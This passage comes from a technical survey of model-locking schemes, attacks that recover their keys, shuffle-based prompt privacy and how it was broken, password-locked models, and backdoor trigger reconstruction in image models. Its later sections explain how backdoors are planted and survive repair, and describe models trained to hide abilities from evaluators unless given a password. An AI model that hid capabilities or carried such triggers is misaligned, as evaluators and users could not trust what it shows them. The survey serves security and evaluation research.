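The number of queries grew faster with key length on the two larger networks. Going from 128 to 196 bits multiplied it by 4.4 on the ResNet and by 5.1 on the transformer. The attack spent most of its time checking layers and correcting mistakes, and this part can grow exponentially, so a key of several thousand bits in the same networks may not be as easy to recover. Still, recovering a 196-bit key, which has 2^196 possible values, took only 122,744 queries, or about 2^17.

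The gradient search found every bit of the 32-bit keys in the MLP and LeNet, but on the ResNet and the transformer it found only 55% to 59% of the bits at any key size, little better than guessing. An attacker could still break the lock on these larger networks by taking the layers one at a time and checking each one, so a designer who tried only the gradient search might have wrongly concluded that the lock was secure on them.

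Li and colleagues attribute the weak gradient results to the size of the larger networks. Another likely reason is that wrong keys barely changed what these networks did, leaving the search very little loss to reduce. The bend check avoids this problem by comparing the chip's exact outputs at inputs where one particular neuron is about to switch, so the neuron's average effect matters little. Linear algebra has a similar advantage over gradient methods on parity problems.

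The tests near switching points need an activation function with a sharp bend, such as ReLU. Li and colleagues used ReLU versions of LeNet and the vision transformer, although transformers often use smoother activation functions. They argue that their attack extends to locks that use other arithmetic operations, alter single weights or protect other types of layer. However, their conclusion that binary key bits are vulnerable applies specifically to ReLU networks.

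### When almost any key works

The ResNet with 196 key bits averaged 94.9% accuracy with random wrong keys and scored 95.2% with the right one. Someone who stole this model to classify photographs could pick a key at random and lose only 0.3 percentage points on average. Nearly all of the 2^196 keys would be good enough for that thief, so the lock provides almost no security against theft. The exact key is still useful to an attacker who wants a perfect copy, for instance to prepare adversarial inputs for a remote system that runs the same model.

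This is far from the accuracy losses of 73% to 80% that HPNN's designers reported. The difference probably comes from how much of the network the key controls. The MLP has 320 hidden neurons, so a 128-bit key controls 40% of them, and wrong keys made the network useless. On LeNet, a 32-bit key left accuracy at 86.7%, while a 128-bit key cut it to 16.4%. The ResNet and the transformer have so many neurons that a randomly placed 196-bit key affects only a small share of them.

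Fidelity, the share of key bits recovered correctly, differed widely from model accuracy in these experiments. On the MLP with a 128-bit key, the gradient search got 88% of the bits right but restored accuracy to only 58.5%. On the ResNet with a 196-bit key, it got 57% of the bits right, and the model reached 95.1% accuracy.

If wrong keys lower a model's accuracy, an attacker may not need a working chip. The lock that Basak and colleagues attacked came in two versions, one that flips the signs of columns of weights and one that swaps neighbouring columns. They broke the swapping version, whose strength its designers had estimated at 2^768 based on 256 key bits in each of three layers. The attack needed only 5,000 labelled images to score its guesses. Testing bits in blocks of eight instead of one at a time took eight times as long and recovered only two percentage points more of the key.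 A new network trained on the same images reached only 59% accuracy, so the stolen weights were far more useful than the images. For convenience, Basak and colleagues used the same key in all three layers, so they searched for 256 bits, not 768. Separate keys would take more trials, and the accuracy signal might be weaker while the other layers remained scrambled.

In the year HPNN came out, Pasquini (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Hiding Keys in Neural Networks*, examined a different network with a secret key, meant to defend against attacks on the model. The paper found that someone with white-box access could extract key bits with relatively little effort.

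### LLA: shuffling instead of flipping

The group that broke HPNN later designed LLA, the lock for large language models introduced earlier. Li and colleagues wanted a wrong key to do serious damage and the key bits to be hard to test separately. They lock a trained model without retraining it, and place the whole key in one feed-forward module. This is the part of a transformer block that expands each token's list of values, applies an activation function and shrinks the list again.

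Large language models tolerate changes to randomly chosen neurons, so LLA selects the neurons that matter most. A few of the module's outputs are abnormally large, and suppressing them badly damages the model. Li and colleagues find the outputs whose average size is more than five times the mean, then choose the neurons that contribute most to them. They tested LLA with 256 to 8,192 protected neurons.

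The key sets switches that shuffle these neurons' values in groups of 16, using 56 key bits per group. Protecting 2,048 neurons takes 7,168 key bits and adds less than 0.1% to the computation.

If LLA only shuffled values, an attacker could exploit cases where a few neurons dominate. The attacker could find those neurons by muting one protected neuron at a time, then try only the possible orders of those few. The model would mostly work even with the others in the wrong places. LLA therefore rotates the values before shuffling them, which spreads the dominant neurons' influence evenly. The rotation uses a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +1 or −1 before scaling. With four values, for example, it can turn 8, 2, 0, 0 into 5, 3, 5, 3. LLA also flips some signs at random.

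The locked module computes

Y = σ(X·W_up·P) · R · K · (Kᵀ·Rᵀ·Pᵀ·W_down)

X is the input, W_up and W_down are the module's two weight matrices, and σ is the activation function. P moves the protected neurons to the front, R is the rotation, and K is the secret shuffle. The transposes Pᵀ, Rᵀ and Kᵀ undo them, so with the right key the output is the same as the original model's. The owner multiplies out each of the two brackets and publishes the results as ordinary weights. The published file therefore contains the step that undoes the shuffle, but only the chip can perform the shuffle.

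Li and colleagues compared LLA with HPNN on four language models of about 4 and 8 billion parameters. Random wrong keys for HPNN usually caused only slight damage, while wrong keys for LLA always made the models unusable. The researchers then removed parts of LLA. Without the careful choice of neurons, or of the block to lock, wrong keys did little harm. Without the rotation, some of the 100 random keys they tried left the model working fairly well because those keys happened to keep most of the critical neurons in place.

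They also replaced the shuffle with HPNN's sign flips and left the rest of the lock unchanged. A gradient search then recovered up to 100% of the key bits on a 4-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1. Against the shuffle, it returned at most 86% of the neurons to their original positions when 256 were protected, and at most 38% when 8,192 were.

Gradient search succeeded against sign flips, though it had barely beaten guessing on the ResNet and the vision transformer. This is probably a side effect of making the lock more damaging, because a wrong key that wrecks the output also gives the search a strong signal to follow.

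The percentages for the two kinds of key are not directly comparable, because random guessing gets half of all sign bits right but puts only one neuron in 16, or about 6%, back in its place. The 38% result, roughly 3,100 of 8,192 neurons, is therefore about six times better than chance.

### How far the tests of LLA go

Each attack on LLA was limited to two hours on one graphics card, and Li and colleagues reported the best of three attempts. The full attack on the transformer with a 196-bit HPNN key had taken almost that long. Someone trying to steal a valuable language model could run a search for weeks on many cards, so these results show only that the lock withstood a brief attack by one method.

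Li and colleagues relaxed the table that describes the shuffle so that each column of fractions had to add up to 1 but the rows did not. The search could therefore end with two positions assigned the same neuron, which no real shuffle allows. They found this the most effective approach they tried. Requiring the rows to add up to 1 as well, as described earlier, would avoid such results and might recover more.

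The paper argues that attacks using switching points should fail, but it doesn't test this experimentally. The locked layer is wider than its input (9,216 values against 3,072 in one of the models), so an attacker can't isolate each neuron. The rotation also ties the key bits together, which makes them harder to test separately. Both arguments are sensible, but three of the four networks in the 2024 study also had layers too wide for the single-bit test, and the attack overcame this by searching and correcting one layer at a time. LLA's better defence is that its whole key is in one layer, so an attacker has no smaller layers of key bits to recover first.

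LLA also depends on the attacker seeing only the model's final outputs. The module's output is a linear function of the key matrix K, so an attacker who could read the values entering and leaving the module on a working chip could find K by linear algebra. Comparing the values just before and after the shuffle would be even easier. Li and colleagues say that LLA resists probing because only delay registers lie between the chip's main processing array and the locking unit. This layout protects the wires inside the chip, but any intermediate results the chip writes to ordinary memory would need protection too.

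The distillation attack that Li and colleagues concede would need to replace only a fairly small part of the model. In their smallest model, the two matrices in the locked module hold about 57 million weights, roughly 1.4% of the model's 4 billion, and the rest of the network is available unlocked. Like HPNN's designers, they argue that fine-tuning a model with a fixed wrong key can take more resources than training from scratch, but an attacker who discards the module and trains a new one doesn't have to work around a wrong key. How many resources this would take is still an open question.

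### Attacks on related locks in 2026

Nobody appears to have published an attack on LLA by early December 2026. But during the year, researchers broke several other schemes that hide a model's weights or data with secret shuffles and rotations.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack that defeats the design with the largest key space. In this design, a secure area of the processor adds random noise to a layer's values, shuffles them, and sends them to an ordinary graphics chip for the heavy computation. To save time, the secure area builds all its noise from a small stored set of vectors, such as ten. An attacker who controls the device first sends in zeros about a dozen times. Only shuffled noise comes back, and the attacker uses it to build a filter that removes the noise from then on. The attacker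 then sends a 1 in each position in turn to see where the shuffle moves it.

One layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 14,336 values to shuffle, so there are about 2^177,000 possible orders. The attack needs around 14,350 queries to find the right one, and it recovered a layer's secrets in about six minutes in a simulation of the design. Saini and colleagues consider the design secure if it uses fresh noise for every computation, but this made the model 37 to 55 times slower. The attack doesn't apply directly to LLA because LLA doesn't send its key-dependent values back and forth in this way.

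*When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes an attack on KV-Cloak, which protects the record a language model stores of a user's text. Like LLA, KV-Cloak combines secret rotations with shuffles. Its designers had cited the b factorial orders of b items as a barrier to brute force, but the attack recovered the hidden tokens without searching through those orders. It relied on the restricted way KV-Cloak adds its extra masking values, and would not work against every combination of rotations and shuffles.

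Other attacks work because many companies build their models by fine-tuning public ones. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that shuffling and rescaling the columns of a weight matrix leaves the direction of each column unchanged. Fine-tuning changes those directions only slightly, so an attacker can match the columns with those of the public model. Zhou and colleagues used this to extract working copies of models protected by several published schemes, including ArrowCloak, which adds a mask to hide the directions. ArrowCloak's designers had supported its security with an argument based on learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe is hard. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes another attack, which finds the direction of ArrowCloak's mask and removes it.

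LLA's shuffle likewise leaves each row of the published matrix intact. If an owner used LLA to lock a model fine-tuned from a public one, an attacker could try applying the same rotation to the public model's weights and matching the rows. The attacker would need to know the rotation, but appears to have it under LLA's threat model, because it is part of the published model and only the shuffle is secret.

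## Locks based on scrambled inputs, key vectors and passwords

HPNN and LLA build their keys into the network's arithmetic, while other locks apply the key to the data. The owner might scramble each picture before it enters the network, mix a secret vector into the values passing between layers, or train a language model to require a password in the prompt. Designers count the possible keys for these locks too, and some counts run to thousands of digits. But in published tests, successful attacks never had to search the whole space, and several didn't look for the key at all.

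### Scrambled pictures

MaungMaung and Kiya's lock applies the same key to every block of a picture, and the owner trains the network on pictures scrambled this way. For blocks of M by M pixels with c colour channels, there are (c×M×M)! shuffling keys and 2^(c×M×M) inversion keys. With c = 3 and M = 4, these are the 48! (about 2^203) and 2^48 keys mentioned earlier. In a third version, the key determines which of the 48 values to encrypt with a method called FFX, so there are also 2^48 keys.

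The same two researchers, then publishing as AprilPyone and Kiya, had presented the shuffling version a year earlier in *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection* (2020). They described it as robust against brute force, but left for future work an attack that improves a key by watching the model's accuracy. In 2021 they ran that attack on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The attack starts from a random key, tries swapping each of the 1,128 pairs of positions once, and keeps a swap whenever it raises the accuracy.

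| Lock, 4 by 4 blocks | Possible keys | Accuracy, right key | Accuracy, random wrong keys | Accuracy, key found by swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 48! | 92.6% | 20.2% | 25.7% |
| Inversion | 2^48 | 93.4% | 12.7% | 37.4% |
| FFX | 2^48 | 92.3% | 18.4% | 81.0% |

Inversion and FFX have the same number of keys, but a search of about 2^10 trials nearly unlocked the FFX network and made much less progress against inversion. MaungMaung and Kiya explain that an encrypted value carries almost no information, so an FFX network relies on the values the key leaves unencrypted, and its accuracy clearly shows when the search has found them. Combining FFX with shuffling reduced the attacker's accuracy to 15%.

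This was a weak test because swapping two bits of an inversion or FFX key never changes its number of 1s, and a random starting key has the right number only about 8% of the time. Otherwise, the search could not have reached the correct key however long it ran. Flipping single bits, as Basak and colleagues did with their lock, would have removed that obstacle.

MaungMaung and Kiya also tested nearly correct keys. One wrong bit in the inversion key lowered accuracy by 9.7 percentage points on average, and one wrong swap in the shuffling key lowered it by 1.8. An attacker who gets that close can use changes in accuracy to guide the search. But random wrong inversion keys give 12.7% accuracy, barely above the 10% expected from guessing the class, so starting the search is probably the hard part.

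Larger blocks allow more keys, but shuffling them lowers accuracy even with the right key. Shuffling blocks of 16 by 16 pixels gives 768! keys, about 2^6,259, and wrong keys do no better than chance, but the right key reaches only 77% accuracy, compared with 95% for an unprotected network. Inversion avoids that loss, but at this block size wrong keys worked almost as well as the right one. That failure depends on the data as well as the key. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, wrong keys for the same inversion lock scored under 1%.

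An attacker can also retrain the stolen network to accept a wrong key. With 1,000 labelled images, networks locked by shuffling or inversion reached about 47% accuracy. With 10,000 images, a fifth of the original training set, they reached 86% and 87% respectively. MaungMaung and Kiya count the locks as robust because these accuracies are lower than those with the right key. They don't report the accuracy of a new network trained on the same images, so it is unclear how much the stolen weights helped.

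### A larger key space that was easier to search

AprilPyone and Kiya (2021) then moved the shuffle inside the network, where there are more values to rearrange. In *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps*, they locked an 18-layer ResNet at five depths and repeated the swapping attack.

| Where the shuffle is | Possible keys | Accuracy, right key | Accuracy, random wrong keys | Accuracy, key found by swapping | Accuracy after retraining on 1,000 images |
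|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 256! (2^1,684) | 94.8% | 10.7% | 20.2% | 69.4% |
| Layer group 1 | 256! (2^1,684) | 95.4% | 9.6% | 16.4% | 78.5% |
| Layer group 2 | 512! (2^3,875) | 95.2% | 10.6% | 23.6% | 74.9% |
| Layer group 3 | 1,024! (2^8,769) | 95.4% | 10.2% | 50.1% | 81.0% |
| Layer group 4 | 2,048! (2^19,580) | 95.2% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 94.6% |

The lock with by far the most keys failed almost completely against the search. Random wrong keys did not work on it, so a designer who tested only those would have rated it as highly as the others. The search did get more tries on this lock, because 2,048 positions form about 2.1 million pairs, while 256 positions form only 32,640. But 2.1 million is about 2^21, a negligible fraction of the lock's 2^19,580 possible keys.

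AprilPyone and Kiya note the result without explaining it. The likely reason is that little of the network comes after the shuffle. A standard ResNet-18 averages each channel straight after its fourth group of layers and then applies one last layer of weights. Keys that differ only in the order of values within a channel therefore have exactly the same effect, and each key has about 2^2,347 such equivalents. Because so few steps remain, each correct swap probably also improves the output whatever the other positions hold. Errors from a shuffle near the input pass through many more layers, which mix them together.

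The paper also argues that a real attacker wouldn't know which layer holds the shuffle. This adds only about five bits to the search, because an 18-layer network has at most a few dozen places to put the shuffle, and trying them all multiplies the work by that number.

An attacker with the weights could run a gradient search over a relaxed shuffle. Neither paper tried this, and there appears to be no published attack of that kind on these image locks. The locks near the input may be stronger than the one near the output, but nobody has tested them hard enough to say by how much.

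### Tests with guessed keys

The image lock grew out of a defence against adversarial examples. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification*, shuffled the pixels in each block of an image with a secret key so that an attacker couldn't work out which small changes would mislead the network. They gave the attacker everything except the key, including the weights and the training data.

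The network scored 91.6% on unaltered pictures and 89.7% under an adaptive attack that could change each value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The attack handled the shuffle with a method from Athalye and colleagues, but it guessed the keys at random. It did no better than an ordinary attack that ignored the defence and cut accuracy to 89.2%. A random guess among 48! keys is almost certain to be badly wrong, so the experiment tested only typical wrong keys. An attacker who first improved the key, as in the swapping attack, might have done better.

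The later *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) tested a wider range of attacks. Attackers could guess the key "randomly or heuristically", average over many transformations, or train a substitute network with their own key and use the images altered against it to attack the real one. The paper reports that the defence withstood all of these attacks. This is better evidence than the first set of tests, but it still covers only the attacks the defence's designers thought to try.

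### Key vectors with infinitely many values

A key doesn't have to be a string of bits. Yan (2026), in *SpanKey*, describes a lock whose keys are lists of real numbers, with a fresh one for every use. The owner picks a few secret vectors b₁ to b_m, which form the rows of a matrix B. A valid key is any weighted sum of them:

k = α₁b₁ + α₂b₂ + … + α_m b_m

All the sums form a subspace, much as all combinations of two arrows form a flat sheet in a room. The lock multiplies each value h inside the network by 1 + γ·tanh(k), where γ sets how strongly the key acts. A second version adds γk to h. Training draws new weights α at every step, so the network learns to work with the whole subspace.

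Training only on valid keys produced a weak lock. On the ten-class photographs, the multiplying version scored 90.4% with valid keys and 90.1% with random vectors from outside the subspace, because the network had learned to ignore the key. Yan calls this key absorption. The most effective remedy was to add a "reject" answer and train the network to choose it whenever the key was invalid. Accuracy was then 90.3% with a valid key and zero with an invalid one.

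An attacker who doesn't know B has practically no chance of guessing a valid key. If the subspace has eight dimensions out of 1,000, on average only 0.8% of a random vector's squared length lies inside it, and the network treats the rest as noise. Yan tested what an attacker who knows B could do against a network that recognizes handwritten digits, with an eight-dimensional subspace. One random vector from the subspace scored 0.992. The best of 300 such vectors scored 0.993, as did a key found with 300 gradient steps.

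The search had nothing to improve. Eight weights stored as 32-bit numbers make a nominal 256-bit key, but every one of those keys works, so the choice among them adds no security. As Yan says, the lock depends entirely on the secrecy of B. That secret can leak through ordinary use, because any eight linearly independent keys determine an eight-dimensional subspace. An attacker who collected eight such keys could produce as many new ones as they liked, and blocking the old ones wouldn't help.

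A lock with constantly changing keys seems unable to avoid this problem, because a network can recognise new keys only if they have something in common, and an attacker who learns what that is can make keys too. When Yan drew both the "valid" and the "invalid" keys at random from the same distribution, with no subspace, the network scored 89.5% with one kind and 89.4% with the other.

Someone who has stolen the weights can also do without B. With no key, the network's accuracy on the digits was 0.9%. After retraining on 50 labelled images, it reached 97.9%, while a new network trained on the same 50 images reached 64.8%. With 5,000 images, the figures were 99.1% and 96.9%. Handwritten digits are an easy task, so 50 examples may not be enough for a larger model, but the comparison with a new network shows how much the stolen weights helped. Yan reports these results, makes no cryptographic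 claims for SpanKey, and recommends it only alongside measures such as limits on queries.

### Shuffles that hide a prompt

Other designers use shuffles to protect the customer's text instead of the model. Someone who rents a large language model may not want the company running it to read their prompts. Cryptographic methods can compute on hidden data, but they are thousands of times slower than running the model normally. Several faster schemes therefore show the company some of the model's intermediate values, called hidden states, in a shuffled order. The hidden states form a table with one row of d numbers for each of the prompt's N tokens.

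At some steps, *PermLLM* (2024) shuffles the numbers within each row and then shuffles the rows, which allows N!(d!)^N arrangements for N tokens with d numbers per row. At others it can shuffle the whole table at once, which allows (Nd)! arrangements. With 50 tokens and 4,096 numbers per row, even the smaller count is about 2^2,163,000. *PermLLM* acknowledges that this is not perfect secrecy in the mathematical sense, but considers it secure in practice because of "an almost infinite number of possible permutations".

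In *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can recover the prompt without searching those arrangements. An earlier version, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), applies the attack to PermLLM and two similar schemes, STIP and Centaur, whose designers had also cited the difficulty of brute force.

The attack guesses the text one token at a time. In most current language models, a token's row depends only on that token and the ones before it. The attacker, who has the model's weights, can run every possible first token through the model and see which one produces a row in the table. Sorting the numbers in each row cancels the shuffle within it, so (3, −1, 7) and (7, 3, −1) both become (−1, 3, 7). Shuffling the rows doesn't prevent the attack either, because only one row depends on the first token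 alone. After finding that row, the attacker sets it aside and tries every possible second token after the first, and so on.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2^780 possible prompts of 50 tokens, but testing one token at a time takes at most 2.5 million tries. Thomas and colleagues needed only about 100 tries per token because they used a language model to suggest likely next tokens. Recovering a 50-token prompt from unshuffled hidden states then took around two minutes.

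They tested the attack on six layers each of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, two openly available models, with 1,000 prompts per layer. When both rows and numbers were shuffled, the attack recovered 97.6% to 99.9% of the prompts exactly.

This search works because the attacker can confirm each token before trying the next, and because different tokens almost never produce the same sorted row. It uses no gradient, so it doesn't depend on a smooth loss landscape. If M tokens matched at every step, the attacker would have about M^N candidates to sort through for a prompt of N tokens, which soon becomes impossible. Thomas and colleagues found that M was close to 1, even with small rounding differences between runs of a model.

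STIP and Centaur also cite a theorem about distance correlation, which measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other. The theorem implies that, on average, a randomly transformed and shuffled vector depends on the original no more than a random projection does. A random projection here is a weighted sum that reduces the original vector to one number. The designers concluded that little information about the prompt survived. Thomas and colleagues reply that one number may be enough to identify the original, because different hidden states will usually give different sums. Identifying one token among 50,000 takes less than 16 bits, and an ordinary 32-bit number can hold twice that. A low average correlation therefore doesn't stop an attacker who can check candidates one at a time.

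The two schemes do hide the table that turns tokens into vectors from the company running the model. Thomas and colleagues argue that the company can easily get around this. Many models reuse the table in their final layer, which the company has in shuffled form. If a model doesn't, the company could build its own list of vectors from repeated requests.

Their proposed replacement, Cascade, divides the tokens of a prompt among several parties instead of showing one party everything in shuffled order. They report that it withstands their own attack and earlier ones. Researchers have also continued to work on disguising the values, for instance in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026), which cites the attack.

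### Passwords in the prompt

A ten-token password for a language model would have the same nominal key space as the ten-token trigger described earlier, about 156 bits. In the best-known experiments on such passwords, the people trying to bypass the lock never searched for the password.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) used password locks to test whether a safety evaluator could uncover abilities that a model was hiding. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the hidden abilities by fine-tuning, without using the password. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards.

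For programming, mathematics and explaining mistakes in code, a single good demonstration of the task was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from than a full solution. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others. Unlocking one subject often unlocked the rest, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords.

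The password controlled when the model used an ability, but the ability was still in the weights, and a little training was enough to change the model's default behaviour. A longer password would not have changed this.

Recovery was not always complete. Fine-tuned models explained mistakes in code much less well than they did with the password. Poor demonstrations gave poorer results, however many there were. Greenblatt and colleagues also used reinforcement learning without demonstrations, rewarding the model for correct answers. This often worked, but it failed on mathematics when the locked model imitated a model so weak that there were almost no correct answers to reward.

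These locks may also have been unusually shallow, because Greenblatt and colleagues added them to models that already had the abilities. To check, they trained small models on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, but the total was still small. They caution that abilities hidden for other reasons might be harder to recover, and note that they did not try to protect their locks against cleverly worded prompts.

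### Replacing the password with a login

Other researchers have since proposed similar passwords for selling access to particular chatbot features. He, Duddu and Asokan (2025), in *LOCKET*, argue that passwords are badly suited to this. Customers can share a password, and an attacker may be able to guess it or extract it from the model. Adding a password for one feature can damage other features, and the provider has to retrain the model for each new feature or customer.

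Locket relies on the provider's usual account check rather than a secret in the model. For each feature the customer hasn't paid for, the provider attaches a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that makes the model refuse one kind of request, such as mathematics or database queries. To make the refusals harder to get around, He and colleagues train each adapter while disturbing the model's internal values in the ways most likely to produce an answer. They also limit the adapters' combined strength, because otherwise the model starts refusing everything.

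He and colleagues compared Locket with their own password lock, which was based on Greenblatt and colleagues' method but trained to refuse instead of giving weak answers. Four kinds of automated attack searched for prompts that would get an answer without permission, and succeeded between 12% and 97% of the time against the password lock but at most 5% of the time against Locket. The password lock also worked poorly when it had to lock several features at once. When it was used to lock both mathematics and database queries, one model still scored 35% on mathematics, compared with 40% when unlocked and zero with Locket.

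The attack figures are approximate, because He and colleagues counted any reply without words such as "sorry" or "I cannot" as a success, whether or not it was correct. Locket also has side effects. In one model, locking general knowledge lowered the mathematics score from 28% to 22%, probably because some general-knowledge questions involve mathematics.

With the credential in the login system, its strength no longer depends on what a neural network has learned. An attacker is left to search the space of prompts, and He and colleagues expect that stronger attacks may eventually get through. Their results also assume that customers can only send prompts and read replies. The model underneath the adapters is unlocked, so anyone who stole its weights could run it without the adapters.

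## Reconstructing triggers in image models

Defenders have done well at finding the triggers that attackers hide in image models. By 2019, researchers could check a face recognition model for small trigger patches in about five hours, even though a patch of the size they planted has 2^600 possible patterns.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

An attacker who controls some of the training data picks a trigger, such as a white square in the corner of a picture, and a target class t. The attacker stamps the trigger on some of the training images and changes their labels to t. Ordinary training then teaches the model f both its normal task and the backdoor. It lowers the loss ℓ(y, f(x)) on an untouched image x with the correct label y, and the loss ℓ(t, f(A(x))) on a stamped image A(x).

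Stamping a trigger on a small share of training images can be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) planted 51 different triggers of 3 by 3 pixels, one at a time, by stamping 1% of the training images. On average, the triggers made the models classify 98.7% of images from other classes as the target class, and the models lost no accuracy on clean images.

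Because the model behaves normally without the trigger, testing it on ordinary pictures does not reveal the trigger. The attacker relies on nobody else finding the pattern, which seems unlikely to happen given how many patterns are possible. A 3 by 3 colour patch has nine pixels with three one-byte colour values each, which makes 27 bytes, or 2^216 possible patterns. If the patch works in only one place on a 32 by 32 pixel picture, the 900 possible places add almost 10 bits to the search. The defender also doesn't know the trigger's size, its shape or the target class.

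### Searching for the smallest patch that works

Trigger inversion uses a model's gradients to construct a trigger instead of guessing patterns. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) introduced the version that most later work builds on in *Neural Cleanse*. They reasoned that making a model classify every picture as a stop sign normally takes a large change to the pictures. If the model has a backdoor to that class, the trigger already has this effect, so the smallest change that works on every picture can be no larger than the trigger. A defender can search for the smallest such change for each class and check whether one class needs a much smaller change than the others.

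The search adjusts two sets of numbers. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the original picture to cover. The pattern Δ holds the colours to cover it with. The stamped picture is

A(x, m, Δ) = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

A pixel with a brightness of 200, a mask value of 0.25 and a pattern value of 0 becomes 150. A real patch covers a pixel completely or not at all, so this is a relaxation like those used against key bits. For each class t, the defender then solves

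min over m, Δ of Σ_x ℓ(t, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ·|m|

The sum runs over a set of clean pictures and is low when the model puts all of them in class t. |m|, the sum of the mask values, measures the size of the patch, and λ sets how heavily to penalise that size. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the patch still moved more than 99% of the pictures into class t.

The result is one patch per class. To find a suspiciously small one, Wang and colleagues calculated the median patch size and the patch sizes' median distance from it. A patch's anomaly index is its distance from the median size divided by 1.4826 times that median distance. They flagged a class if its patch was smaller than the median and had an index above 2. Suppose five classes need patches of size 15, 80, 90, 100 and 110. The median size is 90 and the median distance is 10, so the smallest patch has an index of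 75/14.8, or about 5.

They tested this on six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, and on clean versions of the same models. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. The method was less precise at identifying the target class. It flagged 23 untargeted classes as well as the target in a face model with 1,283 classes, and one untargeted class in another face model.

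The search took 14.6 seconds per class on the 1,283-class model, or 5.2 hours for all classes on one graphics card. Stopping most of the searches early cut this to 1.3 hours. For the largest models, Wang and colleagues estimated that the full search would take up to 17 days. The running time grows with the number of classes and the size of the model, but it hardly depends on the number of possible patterns, because each gradient shows how to change every pixel at once.

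### Why the recovered trigger looks different

The patches Wang and colleagues recovered were not exact copies of the planted ones. The table compares their sizes, measured as the sum of the mask values.

| Model | Planted size | Possible patterns at that size | Recovered size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (greyscale) | 16 | 2^128 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 2^384 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 2^600 | 22.8 |
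| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 2^13,824 | 171 |
| Faces, 2,622 people, square trigger | 3,481 | 2^83,544 | 311 |
| Faces, 2,622 people, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 2^86,352 | 574 |

In the first four models, the recovered patch was in the right place and looked roughly like the planted trigger, though often with missing pixels or odd colours. In the last two, it was in a different part of the picture and looked nothing like the planted trigger. All six recovered patches worked on more than 97.5% of pictures, slightly better than the planted triggers.

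Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the mismatch. The model doesn't learn the trigger's exact shape and colour during training, so a somewhat different pattern may set off the backdoor more effectively. The size penalty also removes any pixels that aren't necessary to set off the backdoor. For the last two models, the attackers had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons strongly, so a wider range of patterns could set off the backdoor.

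Qiao and colleagues repeatedly ran the search on one model with a planted 3 by 3 trigger, starting from different random values. They found a wide range of patterns that formed a continuous region in the space of all possible patches, and many worked better than the planted trigger.

As with keys, the number of guesses needed depends on the share of patterns that work. Suppose a trigger keeps working as long as each of its 27 colour values stays within the correct half of its range. Then 2^189 of the 2^216 possible patterns work, or one in 134 million, and the trigger provides 27 bits of security against random guessing instead of 216. A gradient search needs far fewer tries than random guessing.

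The same tolerance helps the gradient search. In *Gradient Shaping*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023) measured how far they could alter a trigger before it stopped working, for ten kinds of backdoor in models that classify small photographs. The more alteration a trigger tolerated, the better Neural Cleanse distinguished the backdoored models from clean ones, with an r² of 0.60. Ten points is a small sample, but the explanation is plausible. A wide region of working patterns is easier to reach from a random start, and a search with fairly large steps is less likely to jump over it. Current attacks tend to have this tolerance, but Zhu and colleagues also found that a backdoor can work without it, so defenders can't count on it.

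### When removing the trigger leaves the backdoor

A defender who has recovered a trigger can try to remove the backdoor by retraining the model on correctly labeled pictures stamped with that trigger. Wang and colleagues did this with their recovered patches, and the planted triggers' success rates fell from at least 97% to below 7%. That test covers only one pattern, though, and the retrained model may still react to others.

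Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, went looking for the others. The later layers of an image classifier turn each picture into a list of numbers called features, 512 of them in these models. Abad and colleagues averaged the features of clean pictures and of the same pictures with the trigger added. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction d in which the trigger pushes the features. They then altered clean pictures by gradient steps to raise

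J(x) = −CE(f(x), t) + β·⟨φ(x), d⟩

CE is the classification loss for the target class t, φ(x) is the list of features, and the angle brackets measure how far the features lie along d. The first term rewards any change that produces the target class, and the second rewards changes that move the features along d, as the trigger does. Each colour value could change by at most 32 steps out of 255.

The tests covered 24 combinations of three sets of photographs, two kinds of network and four kinds of backdoor. In 21 of them, the network assigned the altered pictures to the target class at least 89% of the time. The rate was 63% to 80% in the other three, which all involved a backdoor whose trigger is different for every picture. Some substitute triggers worked much more often than the originals. On one network, a trigger that bends the picture slightly worked 60% of the time, and its substitutes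 worked every time.

Abad and colleagues then repaired some of the backdoored models with two published methods. Afterwards the planted triggers worked 8% to 21% of the time, where chance is 10%, but new substitutes still worked 63% to 87% of the time. Retraining on the known trigger gave a similar result. They explain that such repairs break the link between one pattern and the target class, but moving the features in direction d still produces that class. Many different changes to a picture can move its features that way. Retraining on the substitutes didn't help much either. In one model with a simple patch backdoor, the same substitutes still worked 98% of the time afterwards.

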